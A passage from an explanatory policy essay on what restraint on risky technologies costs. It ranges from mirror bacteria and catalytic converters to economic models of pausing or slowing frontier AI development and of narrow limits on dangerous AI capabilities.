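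None of these cases involves an early, binding limit on a weapon that a major power thought valuable and could not replace. This is weaker evidence against costly restraint than it seems, because governments have rarely faced such a choice. The clearest occasion came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb and American officials drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

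## Can restraint be made cheaper by acting early or forcing substitutes?

When American officials proposed international control of nuclear work in 1946, only the United States had a bomb to give up. As in that case, restraint often requires few sacrifices at first and more as people invest in a technology, so governments may be able to reduce those sacrifices by acting sooner. They may also be able to reduce them by banning a technology before a good substitute exists, in the hope that the ban will lead someone to invent one.

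### Cheap limits and missing evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge described the difficulty with acting early, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing course is slow and expensive because firms have built factories, workers have trained for the jobs, and customers have formed habits around the product.

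An invented example shows how the dilemma affects a government's decision. Farmers are about to adopt a new pesticide, and scientists will know in ten years whether it poisons groundwater. Banning it until then would cost $10 million in lost harvests. If the government allows it and it proves harmful, the damage will come to $50 million, and farmers will have to spend another $100 million replacing machinery and crop varieties they chose to suit it. With a 10% chance of harm, waiting to ban it costs $15 million on average. The early ban is therefore the better choice, even though it has a 90% chance of proving unnecessary. Without the replacement costs, waiting would cost only $5 million on average and would be the better choice.

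The example assumes that the evidence will become available even if no one uses the pesticide. Often it won't. Opponents of geoengineering, for example, blocked small experiments that might have shown whether it was safe. An early limit is easier to defend when researchers can study the danger without creating it.

### Mirror bacteria

The clearest current attempt to act early concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once, but scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

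In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Their main concern is that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might respond only weakly to reversed ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the breakdown that normally precedes an immune response and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would be unable to infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because common species such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

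A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. But the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and once a safe version existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. For this reason, Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from creating mirror bacteria at all. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) also favours stopping the threat from emerging over controlling its spread afterwards.

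The proposed limits leave most neighbouring research alone:

| What the scientists propose | Research or materials |
|---|---|
| Stop | Any attempt to create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards; making a full mirror genome or enough mirror proteins to build a cell |
| Consider monitoring | Purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA |
| Leave alone | Mirror molecules for research and medicine; most work on building ordinary cells from non-living parts |
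| Consider supporting | Studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules; methods of detecting mirror bacteria |

The cost of these limits looks low, partly because so few people have invested in mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists two American grants from 2019, together worth nearly $4 million, and could not verify how much the European Union and China had spent. The main practical use suggested for mirror bacteria is to manufacture mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But chemical synthesis could probably supply enough of these molecules, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

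Mirror bacteria are an imperfect test of the advantage of acting early, because the substitute is so good that a ban might require little sacrifice for decades. Timing matters more for the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and some researchers want a mirror version that could make mirror proteins in a test tube, without living cells. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he would prefer that nobody made one, since it could speed up the creation of mirror life. Giving it up today would disappoint a few laboratories. If drug companies build their production around mirror ribosomes, a ban will cost far more and will face an industry with money to fight it.

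### What governments and scientists have decided so far

Scientists acted first. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the Science authors, writing in Think Global Health, said that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not fund such work. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

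The firmest step came in July 2026 with the US government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a biological agent more harmful), which, under a footnote, includes creating mirror organisms. Scientists and institutions that fail to report such research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would require further legislation, according to another footnote, so this early limit is binding mainly on people who want federal money.

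Many of those involved think it is too early to go further. In Ireland's article, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, asks what signs would show that it is no longer too early. If Collingridge is right, the first unmistakable sign might be a mirror cell. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) also concludes that governance discussions may need to start before such technologies exist.

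Researchers can narrow the uncertainty without building anything dangerous. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems is weaker, partly because the sugars that immune systems use to distinguish the body's own cells from invaders vary in handedness between species. Fady thinks a laboratory could check this without much difficulty. The results might show that the ban is unnecessary, or a new use might mean that the ban forgoes more benefits. The National Academies report gives the hypothetical example of a mirror microbe that absorbs carbon dioxide. In either case governments could reconsider the ban, but nobody could reverse the release of a mirror bacterium once it had established itself in the wild.

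### Forcing an industry to invent

By the time governments acted on cars and CFCs, large industries already depended on these products, so restricting them cost more than it would have earlier. Governments could still try to lower the cost through technology forcing, which means setting a standard that no existing technology can meet, so that firms have to develop technology that can.

As with the CFC substitutes, a cleaner product has little market while a cheaper, dirtier rival remains legal. A ban removes the rival on a set date, but it encourages research only if firms believe it will take effect on time. Suppose, with invented figures, that research on a substitute costs $100 million and has a 40% chance of success, and that success brings $500 million in profit if the ban takes effect and nothing if it doesn't. The research is worth doing only if the firm thinks the ban is at least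 50% likely to take effect. If most firms doubt it, no substitute will be ready by the deadline, and the government will probably have to back down as they expected.

Exemptions for essential uses can make a deadline more believable, because the government no longer has to threaten to ban products people can't do without. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers kept using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after most other uses had ended. Scheduled reviews let governments tighten the rules when research goes well, and the Protocol's members commission new scientific and technical assessments at least every four years. But if firms expect the government to use a review to relax the rule when none of them has a substitute, each has less reason to develop one.

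### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous American example of technology forcing, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016). Congress required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 90%, starting with the 1975 models, and let them choose the method. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that it was not clear in 1970 how they would do this.

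The target had some technical basis. By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a metal such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers did not install it. An article in Live Science recounts that the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep pollution controls off the market, and that they eventually settled the antitrust case. Like the coolants that chemists knew about in 1981, the converter was an option that no one had reason to develop while the rules allowed something cheaper.

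Carmakers introduced a converter for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in 1975, but under temporary limits looser than the original target. The government postponed the full limits several times, and in 1977 Congress also weakened the limit for nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter that dealt with all three pollutants arrived in 1981. Although the deadline slipped, it got the converter developed and into cars.

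Some of the success came from outside the car industry. Catalyst manufacturers, who had no old product to protect, did most of the work on the core technology. Honda developed an engine that could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for other carmakers to argue that the limits were impossible to meet. Lead ruins the catalyst, so regulators also had to change the fuel, which no carmaker could have arranged alone. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes the rules, introduced from 1974, that required unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

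Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that new cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, and that the air in Los Angeles had 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it has today. Air quality improved less than individual cars did because people drove more. By 1999 the average American was driving twice as many miles as before the Act, according to Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999).

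Carmakers responded very differently to a less credible rule on airbags. The Department of Transportation set out to require airbags in 1969, a year before the Clean Air Act. Carmakers fought the rule in court, later administrations delayed or withdrew it, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. One likely reason is that Congress had written the emission limits into law, with fines of up to $10,000 per car, while officials could abandon the airbag rule without Congress.

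### Do rules usually cost less than forecast?

The evidence that costs usually turn out lower than expected is weaker than it looks, though a regulator might rely on it to set strict limits. Among the 25 rules in their 1999 draft, Harrington and colleagues found that total costs were overestimated twice as often as underestimated. Their published 2000 version also supports the conventional view that forecasters overestimate total costs.

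Harrington and colleagues get a different result when they compare costs per unit instead of total costs. For rules made by the EPA and the workplace safety agency, forecasts of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. A rule's total cost can fall below the forecast just because the rule achieves less than expected. Suppose officials expect a rule to remove 100 tons of a pollutant at $10 a ton, for a total of $1,000. If companies remove only 60 tons, still at $10 a ton, the total is $600, which is 40% below the forecast even though removing each ton costs the same. Errors in forecasting reductions were common, and Harrington and colleagues attribute them to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of predicting what companies would have done without the rule.

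Rules that used economic incentives, such as taxes or tradable permits, were an exception. Their cost per unit was consistently lower than forecast, and unexpected innovation appears to have been an important reason. A company that pays for every ton it emits gains from any cheaper way to cut emissions, including ones that regulators never thought of. Some overestimates arose because agencies changed a rule after estimating its cost, or published the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one.

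Even unbiased forecasting can produce a long record of overestimates. Suppose officials expect ten rules to cost $20 million each, but nine cost $10 million and one costs $110 million. Their estimates were too high nine times out of ten, yet they predicted the $200 million total exactly. A regulator who concluded from the first nine rules that costs always come in below estimates would be badly unprepared for the tenth.

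The CFC evidence is similarly mixed. Dugoua found that the Montreal Protocol led to far more research on substitutes, but Hammitt found that forecasts made after the signing were probably too low.

### Missing and harmful substitutes

Sometimes a ban does not produce a good substitute. Halons, fire-extinguishing chemicals related to CFCs, destroy ozone even more effectively than CFCs. Industrial countries stopped producing them for most purposes at the start of 1994, but three decades later airliners still carried them in their cargo holds because the aviation industry had not adopted an equally light and effective replacement. This caused few problems because airliners could use recycled halon.

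A guaranteed market may not be enough either. Cellulosic biofuel is made from plant material such as grass and wood waste. In 2007 the US Congress required fuel suppliers to use a billion gallons of it in 2013, but producers made less than a million gallons that year, and the EPA had to waive almost the whole requirement. The fuel had worked in laboratories, but nobody had managed to produce it cheaply on a large scale.

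Other substitutes work well but do harm of their own. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, contain no chlorine and so do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a ton of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 tons of carbon dioxide. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% over roughly the next three decades. Some of the coolants now replacing HFCs break down into a very persistent acid, whose effects scientists are still studying.

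HFCs were still a large improvement, even for the climate, since a ton of CFC-12 causes about eight times as much warming as a ton of HFC-134a. Catalytic converters also produce a greenhouse gas, nitrous oxide, which is about 300 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, but few people would give up clean exhaust to avoid it. The value of the permitted alternative, A in the formula for the cost of restraint, should therefore be net of any harm the alternative does. That harm is hard to estimate in advance, which is another reason to schedule reviews.

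### When could a regulator bet on falling costs?

In the first pesticide example, a ban cost $18 million a year with a close substitute and $68 million with a poor one, against $30 million in expected harm. If the close substitute does not exist yet, a permanent ban is justified only if the regulator is more than 76% confident that it will arrive quickly. Such confidence needs more than a general faith in innovation, and is most reasonable when engineers already have a working candidate and know how to tackle the remaining problems. Confidence that safer AI designs will arrive quickly should likewise depend on how far the candidates have been developed.

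Cellulosic fuel shows that a substitute can work and still be too expensive. Cost overruns matter less when the substitute is a small part of what the customer buys. A catalytic converter that costs twice as much as expected raises the price of a car slightly, while a fuel that costs twice as much to make noticeably raises the price of every fill-up. Forcing a substitute is also more likely to succeed when companies outside the industry can supply it, because the regulator then does not depend on firms that would profit from failure.

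A regulator can also reduce the risk by charging a fee instead of imposing a ban. If growers had to pay $30 million a year to keep using the pesticide, they would switch to any substitute that cost them less than that, so inventors would still have a market. If no such substitute appeared, the growers would pay the fee and the country would avoid a $68 million loss. A fee gives firms less incentive to invent than a fully credible ban, but it is easier to make credible because the government would have less reason to abandon it if the research failed.

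A fee makes sense only if society can tolerate some of the harm while it waits for a substitute. Smog clears once cars become cleaner, so a few years' delay in the 1970s was harmful but not disastrous. A mirror bacterium could keep multiplying after a single escape, and charging the laboratory responsible would not undo it. Governments would have to maintain a ban on mirror bacteria even if better ways of making mirror molecules never arrived, and they can promise that much more easily while hardly anyone would lose by it.

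## What would slowing or pausing frontier AI cost?

Unlike mirror bacteria, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) already has paying customers, and its developers expect far more from models they have not yet trained. The cost of a limit depends heavily on whether it takes away the use of current models or the expected gains from future ones.

Most current proposals would leave existing models running. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that "pacing" means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The think tank IFP proposes that companies move staff and compute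 (chips and computing time) from the riskiest automated research to safety work, new applications and inference (running finished models for users).

### What each kind of limit would take away

Under a pause on training, the best permitted alternative (A in the formula for the cost of restraint) is today's AI, so V − A is only the value of getting better models sooner. A limit that also switched off existing models would have a much higher cost of restraint.

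| Limit | Existing services | Better models | Chips and data centres already built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training, with models still on sale | Kept, perhaps expanded | Delayed | Mostly usable for serving customers |
| Cap on compute for research | Kept, perhaps expanded | Arrive more slowly | Mostly usable for serving customers |
| All compute moved to safety research | Lost for as long as it lasts | Delayed | In use but earning nothing |
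| Most AI chips switched off | Mostly lost | Delayed | Idle |

No one in this debate prefers the option in the last row, but countries could end up there. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that countries might have to shut down most of their chips for a time if they agreed on a pause without preparing ways to check compliance. Preparing those checks in advance would therefore make a later pause less disruptive.

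Investment already made is easy to count twice. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre and a new rule then restricts its use. Society loses the services that the rule prevents the data centre from producing. The $10 billion is spent with or without the rule, so adding it to the value of those services exaggerates the loss. The owners do lose if the data centre earns less than they expected, which gives them a reason to oppose the rule.

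The medical and scientific losses are the hardest to estimate and may be the largest. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He sells the technology he is making forecasts about, but the harm of delay does not depend on the exact date. If a cure arrives a year late, people it could have saved die during that year.

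However, a year's pause on training would hold back only the medical progress that depends on better general models. Scientists could go on using today's models, and new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. IFP adds that companies could move some of the freed staff and compute to specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### What the investment figures measure

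In November 2026 Neil Shearing of the research firm Capital Economics estimated that a fall in AI investment could cut US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). In a $30 trillion economy, that is about $90 billion of annual output. The firm considers a recession unlikely if demand for AI services holds up, because data centres take a long time to build and developers would have reason to finish those already under way.

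The effect on the United States is fairly small, partly because much of the hardware comes from abroad. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, American investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, and GDP barely changes. Shearing expects Taiwan and Korea to suffer more from a pullback. His colleague Stephen Brown warns that falling share prices could make American households poorer and lead them to spend less.

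Capital Economics was analysing a retreat by investors rather than a legal limit. A pause that left existing models on sale would help sustain demand for AI services, which the firm's reassuring forecast depends on. But if investors concluded that governments would never allow better models, they might cut spending far more than Shearing assumed. Capital Economics already expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, so some of the decline after a pause would have happened anyway and should not count towards its cost.

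Much stock market wealth depends on expectations about AI. In September, as investors weighed what a slowdown might cost them, AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the past year. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it announced a modest delay on 30 November, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, and one morning's trading is not enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of other news. Still, the rise suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to cost them much.

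| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points of US growth | Spending and production | What people gain from using AI |
| 8% rise in Anthropic's shares | Profits that investors expect | Benefits to customers, harm to everyone else |
| Cures for most major diseases | Social value | Any reliable number |

Only the last row covers what society would lose by waiting, and it has no figure. The investment figures are more precise, but they measure costs that investors hope to recover from later benefits. If a country spent $90 billion less on data centres and the workers and materials went into housing instead, most of the output would not be lost.

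A pause could also last longer than anyone intended. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum and that investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" in which only steady improvements in chips advanced the field. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of not restarting for a very long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget such a valuable technology.

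The history of nuclear power is some evidence that a pause could lead to long stagnation in AI. When reactor construction slowed, the industry lost chances to learn and its costs stayed high. But an AI company could still earn money from its existing models during a pause on training, while a reactor builder without orders has nothing to sell. The risk of long stagnation therefore seems greater under a general shutdown than under a limit that lets companies keep running their services.

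### Three ways to slow the leading companies

The AI Futures Project lists four options for the US government, one of which is a lag on the models that companies may use for AI research. The simplest of the other three is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government can introduce a more flexible rule. The pause would not stop all progress, because engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

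Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much work mixes the two. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of whatever they do with their safety compute, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and raising it once the rule seems to work.

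The last option on the group's list is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government could require, for example, that the risk stay below 1% a month. A company could then advance quickly whenever it had good evidence that doing so was safe, so in principle the ceiling would slow development only where speed is dangerous. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion limit per flight hour that American regulators set for catastrophic aircraft failures.

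In August the group called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. Its blog has since published a sharp criticism of a closely related idea, in which auditors halt a company that cannot show its models are safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors' judgements would be arbitrary and companies would press for approval. Such a system might also stop development for too long and delay the benefits. A ceiling has the smallest downsides of the three options only if the assessors are good at their job.

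Limits on research compute can improve services in the short run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises customers' share from 19% to 51%. Customers would wait longer for better models but would have more than twice as much compute in the meantime. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year.

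### How much would a year of safety research cost customers?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a model from the AI Futures Project's numerical example. The model covers the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. A single company divides its compute between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%), and its total compute doubles every six months.

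The model has two sources of danger. Running a powerful AI is dangerous for as long as it continues, and creating a stronger one is dangerous however slowly the company does it. Slowing down by itself therefore prolongs the first danger without reducing the second. Delay is worthwhile because safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. When safety research gets its usual 5% share of compute, a month of it removes 8.3% of all later danger. Putting all the compute into safety speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7, because extra compute has diminishing returns.

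In Gan's most cautious plan, the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can run its original programme of capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. It puts the rest into safety research and finishes in month 30 instead of month 18. Customers get nothing until then. A cheaper plan starts with 7.5 months of safety research, then splits the compute among safety research, capability research and serving customers.

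| | Full speed | Cautious plan | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of safety research alone | 0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Later shares for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | 21%, 40%, 39% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| Loss of service value over two years | None | All of it | About half |
| Loss of service value over five years | None | 13% | 4.1% |

The two 8% figures rest on different assumptions. The cautious plan leaves an 8% risk if safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's main case, and a 2% risk if it is fully as productive. The cheaper plan leaves an 8% risk only if research is fully as productive. The difference between 13% and 4.1% is therefore largely the cost of allowing for uncertainty about how well safety research works.

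The five-year losses look small because Gan expects AI services to grow extremely fast. At full speed, customers get 13.65 times as much value over five years as over the first two, so losing the first two years removes only about 7% of the five-year total. Faster growth would shrink that percentage further, but it would not reduce the loss to a business that depends on AI this year.

"Service value" is also an invented index. It rises with the square root of the product of model quality and customers' compute, so quadrupling compute doubles it. Gan does not measure revenue, GDP or lives saved by new medicines, and does not weigh the lost services against the lower risk. A rough calculation can do this if we assume that a catastrophe would destroy all five years of services, and that each plan would cut a lower starting risk by the same percentage as it cuts the original one. The plan that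 loses fewer services would then increase expected services if the risk at full speed was above about 4%, and the cautious plan would do so if that risk was above about 14%.

Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, which lie between these thresholds. On those estimates, the cheaper plan would be worth it and the cautious one would not, if only services are counted. But this calculation leaves out the value of human lives and everything after the fifth year. Including either would favour restraint much more strongly, unless the delay itself caused many deaths.

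### What the model assumes about safety research

Gan states plainly that all the model's main inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project suggested, only as an example, that its risk ceiling could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Gan therefore assumes that time spent on safety research is very valuable. The model can show what follows from that assumption, but its results are not evidence that the assumption is true.

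If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main case assumes, no plan can keep monthly risk below the ceiling within the model's 12-month limit on delay. Staying below the ceiling by slowing down would take 25 months of delay if safety research were half as productive as in the main case, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models.

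People who favour slowing down disagree about how long a slowdown would need to last. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more about safety from today's models than from earlier ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a long enough slowdown would forgo many times more services and cures than in Gan's scenario. The United States could not slow down for that long without losing its lead over China, so the estimates for a single year are a poor guide to the cost of the restraint Lifland wants.

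### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan's cautious plan takes everything from customers, which few proposals would do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines where extra compute for safety research should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their services now but does not delay better models. Taking it from capability research leaves current services alone and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but delays everything the finished AI would provide.

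The least harmful way to free up compute depends on what happens to the research compute once the company reaches its goal. If customers can use all of it immediately, they lose a lot from delay, so the compute should come from their share. If they can use none of it, they lose less from delay, and capability research should give up some compute too. In Gan's main case, the answer changes when customers' share of compute after the finish is 63.5%.

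Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use, and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. But it also warns that it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

Suppose customers can use all the freed compute. Gan finds that taking about 10 percentage points of compute from them, and spending most of it on safety early on, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or less than 0.4% of five years' services. This plan sacrifices far less service than the 13% plan and does not delay any new model, but it leaves most of the danger in place.

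The answer also depends on how much compute research uses. When capability research takes more than about 64% of the total, cutting it causes less delay and becomes the cheaper source of compute, even if customers could use everything the cut would free. On Gan's reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of the company's compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On that reading, the accounts support proposals like Larsen and Dean's, which take compute from research and leave customers with more.

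### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Gan compares services with risk but does not say how much risk a given amount of services is worth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, addresses that question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest case, each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time, and incomes then stop growing and the danger ends.

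In Jones's model, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about six today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra income. The right time to stop therefore depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

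| How much each doubling of income is worth | Years of AI | Final income, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Half as much as the last doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

Both rows assume the same technology and the same danger, but in the first, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for vast wealth, while in the second they should stop after less than five years. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, so Jones's model cannot give a single acceptable level of risk. It shows that very large economic gains are not enough on their own to justify high risk, since people who are already comfortable may care little about becoming 50 times richer.

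Jones's conclusion changes if AI also saves lives. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra purchases do, so people who would refuse to risk death for more money might well risk it for a cure. Societies that expect great medical progress from AI should therefore accept more danger than those that expect only higher incomes.

The same reasoning can justify spending a great deal on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value of around $10 million that American regulators place on preventing a death. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Restraint that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a whole year's output, far more than the losses Capital Economics describes from an investment retreat. But the calculation depends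 on knowing that the restraint would lower the risk.

### How many people would die while waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case that delay itself causes deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are already alive, all of whom will die fairly soon without a great medical advance. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

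If such AI lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Someone who now expects to live another 40 years would have a longer expected life with the AI unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 97%. Comparing AI now with no AI ever can therefore justify accepting almost any risk.

Comparing AI now with safer AI later gives a very different answer. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would save everyone still alive unless it caused a catastrophe, a year's delay would save lives on balance when lowering the risk of catastrophe prevented more expected deaths than AI would have prevented during that year. If the risk started at 10%, a year would have to reduce it by about 0.7 percentage points. If it started at 75%, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough,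 since most of the people who died waiting would probably have died in the catastrophe anyway.

In the AI Futures Project's example, a delay of about a year lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, so even on Bostrom's terms the delay would easily be worth it. If a decade of safety research lowered a 10% risk by only one percentage point, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented. In many scenarios, Bostrom prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, when researchers have the actual system to study. He also warns that pauses can backfire, for example if unused chips pile up and make later progress dangerously fast.

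Bostrom leaves out future generations. Counting them would make extinction far worse and justify much longer delays. The huge benefit he finds in moving fast also depends on AI greatly extending human life, and nobody knows whether it can or how soon. If AI brought only ordinary medical progress, each year of waiting would still lead to preventable deaths, but far fewer than 60 million.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

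On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

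*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's current models remain available, so customers lost nothing immediately. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees out of teams that advance the frontier, many of them to alignment work. This may prove a greater loss than the delay, because those people would otherwise have been improving the next model.

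Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Engineers can keep finding better methods and testing them on smaller models, so by the time pretraining begins, the company will have made much of the progress it would have made without the delay. This is largely why the delay was a small sacrifice for the company, and also why it did so little to slow AI down. The six weeks may still bring better security, which an estimate of lost time does not include.

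## Can limits on a few dangerous AI capabilities be cheap?

Slowing a model's development delays all its uses, harmless or not. A narrow capability limit restricts a few dangerous abilities or uses and leaves the rest available. For example, a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon can still help with a spreadsheet just as well. In the formula for the cost of restraint, the best permitted alternative (A) under such a limit is almost the same product as the unrestricted one (V).

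The difficulty is that some knowledge and tools have both harmful and beneficial uses, a property called dual use. A scientist designing a vaccine and a terrorist planning an epidemic need some of the same facts, so a limit that stops the terrorist may also stop the scientist.

### How overlap raises the cost

Suppose a country gets $1 billion of value a year from an AI model, and criminals use one of its abilities to do $60 million of damage. The developer can block that ability for $10 million a year, but the block also stops any useful work that depends on it. With these invented figures, the net benefit of the block depends heavily on how much useful work it stops.

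| $ million a year | Little overlap | Some overlap | Large overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of useful work blocked | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| Value of that work | 1 | 20 | 300 |
| Running the block | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of restraint | 11 | 30 | 310 |
| Damage avoided | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Decision | Block | Block | Leave alone |

If the block stops every criminal, it is worthwhile as long as it stops less than 5% of the useful work. If half of the criminals found another way to do the same damage, the block would avoid only $30 million in damage, and it would be worthwhile only if it stopped less than 2% of the useful work.

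### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

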